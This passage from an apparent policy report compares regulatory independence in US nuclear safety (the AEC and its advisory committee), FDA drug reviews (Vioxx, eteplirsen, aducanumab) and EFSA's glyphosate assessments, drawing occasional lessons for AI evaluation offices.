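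The commissioners could still reject the committee's advice, but from then on the public could see when they did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, describes the letters as the committee's formal advice and stresses the influence of the committee's public meetings since 1973. Price had warned that publication would make such reports less candid. He may have been right, but there is no way to check what the committee would have written in private.

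### The Supreme Court and the accident of 1966

The unions' challenge meant the AEC had to review its own decision. It borrowed an examiner from another agency to hear the evidence but kept the final ruling for itself. Its officials disagreed about what their staff should do at the hearing. Price wanted the staff to build a record that supported the permit, because the Commission had already decided, while the AEC's top lawyer wanted them to stay neutral and bring out all the relevant evidence. In 1959 the Commission confirmed the permit.

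An appeals court then declared the permit illegal by two votes to one. It held that the AEC must be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it, and the majority thought Congress had meant the AEC to proceed step by step. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". When the Court ruled, construction had been under way for almost five years.

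The justices ruled on what the AEC was allowed to do and left the agency to judge whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, wrote to Anderson that the AEC could make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

The reactor started up in 1963. On October 5, 1966, a loose piece of zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

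The advisers' main fears were that heat would strengthen the chain reaction, and that melted fuel might collect into a new critical mass and break the containment. Neither happened in the accident. It fits better with a letter Brooks wrote in June 1956, in which he argued for a prototype because new designs always bring surprises, many of them in details that look trivial. A loose plate is one such detail, although a prototype without that plate would not have revealed the problem.

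The accident did not prove the AEC right either. The reactor was running far below full power at the time, and one accident that stays inside the building is little evidence of how likely a worse one is. The advisers' claim was about the evidence available in 1956, which was thin regardless of what happened later. The AEC was betting that research during construction would fill the gaps, so one would have to judge that bet by the research rather than by the accident.

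### Emergency cooling

The second dispute was about ordinary water-cooled reactors. After such a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, this heat can melt the core, so every plant has an emergency system that pumps in more water.

Experts had once worried less about this because they trusted the containment building to hold even a melted core. That changed in the 1960s as companies ordered much larger reactors. The advisory committee warned of the danger and pressed the AEC to set up a task force, which concluded in 1967 that a melted core could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. The public's protection now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

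The AEC had planned a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s, but the project kept falling behind schedule. The agency moved money from this and other safety research to its favourite project, the fast breeder reactor, despite complaints from its advisers and its own regulatory staff. Its promotional goals therefore affected which safety results existed, without anyone having to alter a result.

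In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a small model of a reactor. They heated a simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break.

The model was a poor copy of a power plant. Its core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a real one, and its water channels were laid out differently, so the tests didn't show that real emergency systems would fail. But the results surprised the people who ran the tests. Calculations similar to those the AEC relied on to predict how real plants would behave had failed to predict what happened in the model.

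According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information about them even from its overseers in Congress. Power companies were pressing for faster licences, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder. In June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC announced interim rules for emergency cooling. The rules limited how much heat a reactor could generate and would make some plants run at lower power, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded two years earlier, called them "operationally vague and meaningless".

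### Dissent at the hearings

The AEC held one long hearing on the rules to avoid repeating the argument for every new plant. Buck, a historian at the Energy Department, dates the sessions from January 27, 1972, to July 25, 1973. They took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

The hearing exposed disagreement among the AEC's own experts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* quotes testimony by Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who said that his group did not know at first that anyone inside the nuclear community shared its views. Its members then met researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Idaho test station, and were surprised that the researchers' reactions were so similar to their own. As the hearing went on, Ford said, more of these researchers openly took a position quite different from the AEC's.

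Ford opposed the AEC and had every reason to emphasise this, but Walker and Wellock broadly support his account. They write that scientists at the national laboratories shared some of the group's reservations, though not its alarmist language, and that the hearing revealed divisions over the value of the interim rules. The AEC's public statements in 1971 gave no sign of these disagreements. The hearing exposed them because critics could take part and it lasted long enough for the critics to find out whom to ask.

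The final rules of December 1973 made small but important changes to the interim ones, but the AEC wrote both, so their similarity is not independent evidence that it had been nearly right. Later research is better evidence. Large-scale tests from the late 1970s onwards suggested that the 1973 rules had left a generous safety margin, and in 1988 regulators let companies use more realistic calculations. The AEC's engineers were therefore probably right that emergency cooling was basically sound, but the agency had given people good reason to doubt them by hiding the awkward tests and rushing out the rules.

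### The split of 1974

Critics now had a strong argument that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. Besides the cooling dispute, they pointed out that the AEC had refused to regulate the hot water that plants discharged into rivers, lost a major environmental lawsuit in 1971 and had to abandon a plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine.

The hearings helped to discredit the old arrangement, but the energy crisis had more influence on the timing of the split. Without it, the arrangement might well have survived for some years longer. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency, presumably to get plants approved faster. The same legislation would combine the government's scattered energy research. Industry and its opponents could therefore support the split for opposite reasons. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization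 Act on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

The new commission had no duty to promote reactors, which left it freer to correct its predecessor. The AEC had ordered a study of accident risks in 1972, and the final version in 1975 described the risks of nuclear power as very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or plane crashes. After criticism from inside and outside the agency, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

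But the NRC's independence from promoting nuclear power did not secure the public's trust. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and sharply reduced its flow. About half the core melted, though the containment held. For days, experts gave conflicting accounts of whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The NRC's reputation suffered along with the industry's, since even people who did not suspect it of favouring the industry had reason to doubt that it understood what was happening.

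### The committee after the 2025 order

The advisory committee still exists, but its role is shrinking. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary" to meet its legal obligations. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, also requires the committee to focus its reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Trump also told the NRC to cut its own staff and rewrite its regulations with help from the president's budget office and the administration's cost-cutting team. The following month he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before Hanson's term was up.

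The 1957 law limits how far such an order can go. As of January 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page listed reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards as the committee's minimum legal duties. The committee can do other work if the commissioners ask. It reports directly to them rather than to the NRC's staff, and most of its meetings remain open to the public. But the commissioners also appoint its members, and the law sets a maximum of 15 and no minimum, so they can weaken the committee by leaving seats empty.

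The NRC's page also paraphrases the order as limiting reviews to issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". Read literally, that is narrower than "novel or noteworthy", and someone could use the narrower wording to keep a subject off the agenda.

In July 2026, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues found in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the current reforms were making the NRC more efficient, but warned that further changes needed careful targeting to avoid undermining public confidence. Their report covers the reforms as a whole, so the efficiency gains are not evidence that cutting the committee helped.

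A design as new as the Fermi breeder would still get a review and a public report. It is less clear whether the larger reactors that the committee warned about in the 1960s would. They were scaled-up versions of a familiar type, and an official in a hurry could have argued that they were not truly novel.

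## Medicines: reviewers and approvers under one roof at the FDA

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission but has not split the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US. The scientists who review a new drug work for the officials who approve it, so the reviewers are embedded evaluators. Those officials have overruled reviewers in publicly visible disputes, but doctors and insurers still rely on the FDA's reviews.

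### How a drug review works

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA the data from its trials. A team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists checks the data, often by redoing the company's analysis, and writes reviews. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the director of the office above the team usually signs the decision. That director answers to the head of the Office of New Drugs, who answers to the director of the FDA's drug centre. The president appoints the commissioner, who heads the agency.

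For difficult applications, the FDA also consults an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee hears both the company and the reviewers in public and then votes. The FDA generally follows its advice but doesn't have to, as the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce noted in *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022).

Industry fees covered about 65% of FDA's spending on human drugs in the early 2020s, and a little under half of its whole budget, according to the agency's figures. A company owes the application fee, usually more than $4 million, whether or not FDA approves the drug, so the agency doesn't lose the fee by rejecting it. But the law that authorizes the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry. The fees therefore probably give companies more influence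 over how fast reviewers work than over any single decision.

### Vioxx: a warning from the drug safety office

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. The next year, a Merck trial called VIGOR found that a high dose carried five times the heart attack risk of an older drug, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, then spent nearly three years studying the question with the health care company Kaiser Permanente. They used the records of 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 had taken its competitor Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*.

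Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the Senate Finance Committee that high-dose Vioxx carried 3.7 times Celebrex's risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. For the low dose the figure was 1.5. The usual way to turn such a relative risk into a number of people is:

extra cases = patient-years on the drug × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

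If the normal rate were 10 cases per 1,000 patients a year, a relative risk of 1.5 would mean 5 extra cases per 1,000, and a relative risk of 3.7 would mean 27. Graham's study estimated a total of nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. The relative risks from VIGOR and a later Merck trial, APPROVe, gave 88,000 to 139,000. Graham thought 30–40% of these people had died, which would be roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

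Graham considered the higher range more realistic, partly because the FDA itself treats randomised trials as the best evidence. The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, so it would overstate the danger of Vioxx if naproxen protects the heart, as Merck claimed. Graham cited another study that found no such protection. His own study compared Vioxx with Celebrex and would understate the danger if Celebrex also harms the heart.

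In August 2004 Graham was about to present the study at a conference and conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. By Graham's account, managers pressed him to change the conclusion and threatened to block the presentation. The head of the Office of New Drugs suggested a change because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. At a meeting on September 22, a senior drug safety manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later, Merck withdrew Vioxx because APPROVe had confirmed the risk. A journal had accepted Graham's paper by then, but managers had still not cleared it for publication at the time of the Senate hearing.

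FDA officials defended their record at the hearing, according to HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004). They had changed the drug's label in 2002 to mention heart attacks, though Graham said the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that two medical professors who examined company and FDA documents for the senators generally agreed with Graham's criticisms.

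Graham's office could not restrict a drug on its own. It had to persuade the office that had approved Vioxx, which would have had to admit a mistake. Graham also objected to the standard of proof. The FDA wants strong statistical evidence that a drug works before approving it, which protects patients. But if managers demand equally strong evidence of harm before acting, a harmful drug can stay on the market. An AI office that called every model safe until a test proved it dangerous would have the same problem.

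Merck ended the dispute by withdrawing the drug, so no formal procedure settled it. The FDA posted Graham's study report on its website on election day, and *The Lancet* published the paper in January 2005. The public learned through the Senate hearing that Graham had been pressured.

An outside panel did not settle the question either. In February 2005 it voted 17–15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The New York Times found that ten of the voters had ties to makers of this type of painkiller, and that without their votes the result would have been 14–8 against.

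The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the drug safety system in 2006. It recommended that the FDA's safety office share authority with the approving office over drugs already on sale, but did not propose a separate agency. It also recommended a six-year term for the commissioner, fewer committee members with financial conflicts, and power for the FDA to order new studies and warnings.

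Congress adopted part of this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The FDA can now order label changes and further studies after approving a drug. It must publish its reviews of drugs with new active ingredients soon after approving them, including disagreements within the team, and managers may not alter a reviewer's finished review. If managers have not cleared an employee's scientific article within 30 days, the employee may send it to a journal with a disclaimer. This rule would probably have let Graham submit his paper without clearance. Congress did not give the commissioner a fixed term.

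### Eteplirsen: a formal appeal against the centre director

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin, and most die between their teens and their thirties. The company Sarepta designed eteplirsen to help about 13% of patients make a shortened form of the protein. The drug's main trial had 12 patients, four of whom took a placebo for the first 24 weeks, after which everyone took the drug. Eteplirsen did not improve the distance the boys could walk.

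Sarepta could still seek accelerated approval, which FDA can base on a laboratory measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided the company runs a further trial. Sarepta's measurement was dystrophin. In a second study, patients' average level rose by an amount equal to 0.22% to 0.32% of a healthy person's level, depending on how readings too low to measure reliably were treated. Both sides accepted that the rise was real but disagreed about whether so little dystrophin would help anyone. No regulation defines "reasonably likely". Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed the decision, thought patients would need about 10% of the normal level, according to BioPharma Dive.

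FDA's *Summary Review* (2016), the published file on the drug, shows how isolated the centre director, Janet Woodcock, was:

| Who | View of accelerated approval |
|---|---|
| Review team, including statisticians and pharmacologists | Against |
| Advisory committee | Against, 7–6 |
| Ellis Unger, office director | Against |
| John Jenkins, head of the Office of New Drugs | Against |
| Janet Woodcock, centre director | In favour |
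| Luciana Borio, acting chief scientist | Against |
| Robert Califf, commissioner | Deferred to Woodcock |

The vote was less close among the committee's ten scientific members, who voted 7–3 against. The consumer representative and both patient representatives voted in favour.

Woodcock told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but think little about rejecting one that works, a mistake whose harm falls mostly on patients. She argued that accelerated approval is meant to tolerate more uncertainty, with a further trial to catch mistakes. Unger replied that she had shown no link between a rise of about 3 parts per thousand and any benefit. Borio pointed out that animal studies suggested much higher doses might work better, and that a child receiving weekly infusions could need a permanent catheter. She also feared that approval would encourage other companies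 to apply with weak data.

The FDA's procedure for such disputes dates from 2009. An employee who disagrees with a decision writes a statement, the next manager up replies in writing, and the employee can appeal as far as the centre director. In serious cases the director can appoint a temporary panel to advise on the dispute. After that, a board chaired by the chief scientist checks whether the centre heard the employee's case and considered all the evidence. The commissioner then decides whether to send the dispute back.

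This procedure was not designed for a dispute with the centre director. Woodcock was both a party to the dispute and the person who was supposed to make the final judgment on the science. She and Unger agreed to skip the temporary panel, which he thought pointless because she had made up her mind. He appealed to the board on July 18, 2016.

Three weeks later, the board found that Unger had been given a fair chance to argue his case. But Woodcock had told the team on May 4, before she had seen even drafts of their final reviews, that she intended to approve the drug. When she later sent them her reasoning, most of the team offered no substantive criticism because they saw no point. The board feared that her early involvement had "chilled scientific debate". It urged Califf to review the science thoroughly or ask a panel of experts to do so.

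Califf did not appoint a panel. He wrote that he would overrule a centre director only if the available data could not support the decision, and he found that Woodcock had not given in to outside pressure. According to CQ Roll Call, he also thought it inappropriate for a political appointee to change her decision. He was "troubled" that Woodcock had told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that without an approval it would lack the money to keep studying such drugs. The company's finances are a consideration for risk management, and she had raised them while defending a scientific judgement. Califf asked her about the remark and concluded that her decision rested on the evidence.

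The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19 and released the file that week. The file included the arguments on both sides and the dystrophin readings for each patient in the second study. Lincoln Daily News reported that the lead reviewer had recently quit.

Califf warned that the flaws in Sarepta's trials should not set a broad precedent. But three years later, the head of the Office of New Drugs granted Sarepta's appeal over a similar drug, golodirsen, despite Unger's objections. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that the same official criticised the company for being late with eteplirsen's follow-up trial. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a follow-up trial of golodirsen and another related drug had missed its main goal. That result supports Unger's doubts about the dystrophin measure, though the trial did not test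 eteplirsen.

### Aducanumab: approval against a unanimous committee

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an interim analysis suggested that both would fail. Fuller data later made one trial look successful, but not the other. The FDA and Biogen then set up a joint working group to analyse the results. The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over a year, and the FDA had no clear record of the total.

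FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, although FDA's offices disagreed about the drug. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted into the company's section. FDA's statisticians objected that the trial results were inconsistent, and the briefing papers included a dissenting statistical review. On November 6, 2020, none of the committee's 11 members supported approval.

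In April 2021 an internal FDA council also reacted unfavourably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead, because the drug reduces amyloid plaque, a build-up in the brain associated with Alzheimer's. Nobody had asked the advisory committee about that option. The FDA approved the drug on June 7. Three committee members resigned within days, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

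Managers in the drug centre settled this dispute in internal meetings, without an appeal to the commissioner like Unger's. The public could read the briefing papers and watch the committee meeting, and FDA published its decision memorandum after the approval. But FDA did not publish the review of its own dealings with Biogen, which it had carried out after complaints from the consumer group Public Citizen and finished eight days before the approval. FDA found no evidence that the early contacts were improper, but judged the joint briefing document inappropriate given the disagreement among its offices. These findings became public only when the House committees reported in December 2022.

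Doubts about aducanumab still led several hospitals and insurers to refuse to use or pay for it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had imagined peak sales of $18 billion a year but took in $3 million from the drug in 2021. It gave up the drug in 2024, before completing the follow-up trial. Lecanemab, a related drug that also clears amyloid, slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. The FDA's theory about plaque may therefore have been partly right, but that does not show that aducanumab worked.

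### How FDA kept its credibility

After eteplirsen and aducanumab, people could distrust the FDA's decision and still trust its reviewers, because they could read what the reviewers had written. A hospital deciding whether to use aducanumab did not need a second agency to test it, because the statisticians' objections were already public. By contrast, the public learned of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 from a blog post by the company CAISI had tested.

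Routine publication also helps. FDA approves around 50 drugs with new active ingredients in a typical year and publishes the reviews for each, mostly without controversy. Officials therefore don't have to decide in the middle of a dispute whether releasing a review would embarrass someone. The appeal rules also existed before Unger needed them. They forced Woodcock's critics and Califf to put their reasons in writing, and they gave Unger an alternative to leaking or resigning.

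Neither safeguard changed the outcome, since FDA approved both drugs. For a long time, publication also didn't cover mistaken rejections, because the 2007 law applies only to approvals. When FDA rejected a drug, the public usually learned only what the company chose to disclose. FDA began publishing its rejection letters in 2025.

It is hard to know how much these safeguards contributed. No company can sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, so the agency would have survived anyway. The Vioxx dispute, in which there was no formal appeal and little was published at the time, led to a Senate hearing and a new law, but it also involved far more deaths than the other two disputes.

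### New leaders and new advisers in 2025 and 2026

Publication and appeals help only if reviewers feel free to write what they think. The FDA lost many staff in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and the White House withdrew its next nominee, Heidi Overton, in November after support among Senate Republicans wavered. Some analysts expected the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

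The drug centre has changed directors even more often. Michael Davis, whom the health department made permanent director in September, is at least the fifth person to run it since January 2025, counting acting heads. Califf's deference to Woodcock in 2016 was easier to defend because she was a career official with 30 years at FDA. Deferring to the centre director protects the science much less when directors leave within months.

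Advisory committees have changed too. In 2025 officials held several discussions outside the usual committee system with hand-picked experts who did not vote. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a formal committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits and safety. The peptides are unapproved drugs popular with supporters of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The committee included people who promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. In the eteplirsen and aducanumab disputes, officials had to overrule a committee in public, an embarrassment they can avoid by choosing sympathetic members.

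The Vioxx vote shows that FDA advisers had conflicts of interest before Kennedy's appointees arrived. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study that found frequent ties between these representatives and groups funded by drug companies. In September, the FDA announced a national drive to recruit a wider range of committee members. Its effect on the committees' independence will depend on whom officials pick.

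In June 2026 the FDA still published its scientists' criticisms of the data on Moderna's flu vaccine before an advisory meeting, according to Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*. But the agency had refused to review that vaccine earlier in the year, so the criticism may not have gone against what its leaders wanted. A published review opposing a drug that the leaders favour would be better evidence that reviewers are still free to dissent. If no such reviews appear, outsiders won't know whether the reviewers agree with their leaders or, like most of the eteplirsen team, have decided that objecting is pointless.

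## Glyphosate: a separate European assessor that was doubted all the same

FDA reviewers work for the officials who approve drugs, whereas in 2002 the EU put its food and pesticide scientists in a separate organisation, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and left the decisions to the European Commission and the member states. An independent EU agency for AI would follow much the same pattern. Despite this separation, EFSA still faced a long dispute over glyphosate, the active substance in the weedkiller Roundup.

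### Why the EU separated the science from the decisions

For years British ministers told the public that beef was safe despite BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle. In March 1996 they announced that ten people had a new form of a human brain disease, most likely caused by exposure to BSE. A European Parliament inquiry then accused the Commission of putting the beef market before public health. It also found that British members had too much influence on the veterinary committee advising the Commission.

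The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) founded EFSA and defined risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment". The Red Book had drawn the same distinction in 1983 but advised against moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies. Under the regulation, decision-makers must take EFSA's opinions into account but can also weigh other legitimate factors and act before the science is certain.

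EFSA has much more formal independence than any of the AI offices. It can start an assessment on its own initiative, and it must publish its opinions and any minority views. Commission officials may attend its experts' meetings but "shall not seek to influence discussions". Its director serves a renewable five-year term, and only a majority of the 35-vote board can remove the director. Each of the 27 member states has a seat on the board, and the rest go to representatives of the Commission, the Parliament, consumers, environmental groups, farmers and industry.

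For pesticides, assessment and decision are less separate than this suggests. A company submits a dossier of studies, and one or more national authorities write the first assessment. EFSA staff and experts employed by national authorities then review that draft, according to EFSA's *Glyphosate*. The Commission proposes a decision, and the member states vote on it. National governments therefore supply many of the assessors and also help make the decision, though usually through different officials.

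### Two verdicts in eight months

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence of cancer in people and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals (The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen*). In November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" (Nature's *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk*, 2015).

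Specialists quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought IARC and EFSA were probably both right in their own contexts, because they assess different things. IARC studies hazards, things that can cause harm at some dose. EFSA assesses risk, which also depends on how much of the hazard people encounter, so it has to judge whether a pesticide is safe at the doses people actually get.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't resolve the dispute. EFSA said that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard at all, rather than that it could cause cancer only at doses nobody receives. IARC had reached the opposite conclusion on the same question. The remaining explanations for the disagreement are about evidence.

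IARC considers only publicly available studies, while EFSA also used confidential studies that companies had commissioned for regulators. Company studies usually follow standard protocols and include detailed data on each animal, which many journal articles lack. But outsiders could not check the confidential ones, and the companies that paid for them wanted the product approved.

The two bodies also assessed different things. EFSA assessed only glyphosate itself, because the EU approves active substances and leaves finished products to national authorities. IARC included studies of products, which contain other chemicals. If a product damages DNA and pure glyphosate does not, both verdicts could be correct. But farmers spray the product, so EFSA's verdict would not settle whether spraying is safe.

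Finally, they read some of the same animal experiments differently. According to EFSA (2015), IARC found significant effects in two rat studies and rising trends in two mouse studies, all of which the EU reviewers discounted. The choice of statistical test can be enough to cause this kind of disagreement, as an invented study with 50 mice in each group shows:

| | No glyphosate | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
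|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with tumours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

One method compares the high-dose group with the undosed mice. If glyphosate had no effect, chance alone would put all three tumours in the high-dose group about 12% of the time, above the usual 5% cut-off. Another tests whether tumours increase with dose across all four groups. Chance would produce a trend at least this strong only about 2% of the time, so a scientist could honestly report either a significant effect or none, depending on the method.

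The EU reviewers had reasons to be cautious about the tumour findings. EFSA considered tumours at very high doses unreliable evidence because such doses can make animals ill in general ways. Researchers also check each animal for many kinds of tumour, and about five in every 100 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level by chance. Nearly a hundred scientists, some of whom had worked on IARC's review, still wrote to the Commission that the EU assessment was seriously flawed.

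Later studies of people have not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. A study of about 54,000 American pesticide applicators, published in 2018, found no link with cancer overall. A 2019 analysis that pooled the most exposed groups from several studies found a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Regulators elsewhere, including the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), have mostly agreed with EFSA, but they used many of the same company studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

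### The rule for diverging opinions

In its original form, Article 30 of EFSA's founding regulation required EFSA to watch for conflicts with other scientific bodies and share information with the body involved. If the disagreement was substantial and the other body belonged to the EU or a member state, the two had to resolve it or publish a joint document explaining it. In 2015, EFSA set out a procedure for disputes with national bodies, which included a list of all the cases.

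The rule didn't require a joint document in EFSA's best-known dispute, because IARC belongs to neither the EU nor a member state. EFSA published its own account of the differences, but readers had to compare it with IARC's version themselves.

The EU rewrote Article 30 in 2025. Since January 1, 2026, it has covered any "other bodies carrying out similar tasks", with no explicit limit to European ones. If the two bodies can't agree, they must publish a report identifying the contested issues, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the disagreement, including differences of method. A joint report of this kind on glyphosate would have saved outsiders a lot of work.

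The new rule is still weak. EU law can't force an agency of the World Health Organization to help write a report. EFSA, a party to the dispute, decides whether a divergence exists. There is no deadline, nobody has to decide who is right, and the Commission has no duty to reply. The rule covers opinions from official bodies, so a single study by a university or research institute would probably not trigger it.

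### The charges against EFSA

Critics' first charge was that EFSA had not really done its own assessment. PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, called EFSA's work a copy of the German assessment and the industry dossier in a press release titled *EFSA's (un-)scientific opinion*. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) had written the first draft. In 2019 an analysis for members of the European Parliament classed about half the text in BfR's chapters on published health studies as plagiarism.

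BfR replied that authorities normally reuse an applicant's text when they have checked it and agree with it, and EFSA also defended the practice. This is reasonable for a description of how many rats a laboratory used, but much less reasonable for a judgement about which studies to disregard. The 2019 analysis found that BfR had even copied the applicants' explanation of how they evaluated the literature and presented it as its own approach. Since BfR didn't mark the copied passages, readers could not tell whether they were reading the applicants' view or BfR's.

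Critics also objected to the unpublished company studies. EFSA replied that the law requires companies to prove their products safe at their own expense, and that it had to protect their commercial secrets. Making companies pay spares taxpayers the cost of the tests, but confidentiality meant people had to trust EFSA's reading of studies the public could not see.

The third charge concerned experts' outside interests. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2017 that 46% of the experts on EFSA's scientific panels had financial ties to industry. EFSA, which used a narrower definition of a conflict, disputed the figure. The figure has little bearing on glyphosate, because staff and national officials do most of the work on pesticide reviews. EFSA checks and publishes those officials' declarations of interest.

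Critics therefore did not mainly accuse the Commission of telling EFSA what to find. Separation may well have helped prevent that, as intended, but EFSA still depended on the industry for data and on national authorities for drafts. An AI office outside government would have a similar problem if the developer supplied both the models and the first account of how to test them.

### The 2019 rulings and the transparency law

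Anthony Tweedale and four members of the European Parliament went to court to see the glyphosate studies. Tweedale had asked for two toxicity studies that were "key" to setting the daily intake EFSA considered acceptable. The members of Parliament wanted the methods and results of 12 unpublished cancer studies (Burchi, 2019, *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information Related to Glyphosate*).

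EU law lets an agency withhold documents to protect commercial interests, but not when the information concerns emissions into the environment. The central question, which Morvillo discusses in *General Court Orders Disclosure of Glyphosate-related Scientific Studies*, was whether a toxicity study counts as such information. On March 7, 2019, the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to disclose such studies. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019), the public is entitled to know how emissions could affect the environment as well as what they consist of. Farmers deliberately release glyphosate into the environment, so the studies counted as information on emissions.

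The EU was already changing the law. More than a million people had signed a petition to ban glyphosate and to have regulators rely only on published studies. Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, still allows regulators to use company studies but requires EFSA to publish them, except for confidential parts, once it accepts an application as valid.

The regulation also makes it harder for a company to hide a study it dislikes. Companies must tell EFSA about each study they commission for an application, including its start date and the laboratory, and EU laboratories must report the study too. If a company leaves out a study it had registered, or submits one it hadn't, EFSA can't accept the application unless the company gives a valid reason. If the company resubmits the application, the assessment starts after a six-month delay.

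Otherwise, a company with several results could submit only the most reassuring one, much as an Illinois developer could approach several auditors and hire the most lenient. A developer that tests a model repeatedly before launch could choose among its results in the same way.

A company seeking a renewal must also submit its planned studies for public comment before running them. In serious controversies, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study to check the evidence. EFSA can't use this power without the Commission's request, although it has a general power to commission research.

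The reform also gave governments a larger formal role. Previously, EFSA's board had 14 members chosen for their expertise, plus a Commission representative. Now each government nominates a member. These members must promise to act independently, but a critic could say that the states that vote on pesticides also control most of the votes on the assessor's board.

### The 2023 renewal

Makers of glyphosate applied for another renewal in December 2019. This time France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden wrote the first assessment together. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which classifies the hazards of chemicals, examined the cancer question separately. EFSA and ECHA received 416 submissions in a public consultation. The final assessment report had about 11,000 pages, more than twice the usual length.

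In May 2022 ECHA's risk committee again found that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Glyphosate ECHA classification* (2022) accused ECHA of dismissing strong evidence. Replying to another critical report, ECHA (2022) said its committee had considered all the information in the national assessors' report and all the comments.

EFSA finished its review of glyphosate in July 2023 and reported no "critical areas of concern". EFSA calls a concern critical only if it affects every proposed use of a substance, so this finding did not rule out risks from particular uses. EFSA also listed gaps in the data and found a high long-term risk to wild mammals for 12 of the 23 proposed uses. Decision-makers could have read the report as grounds for approval, tighter limits or a shorter renewal.

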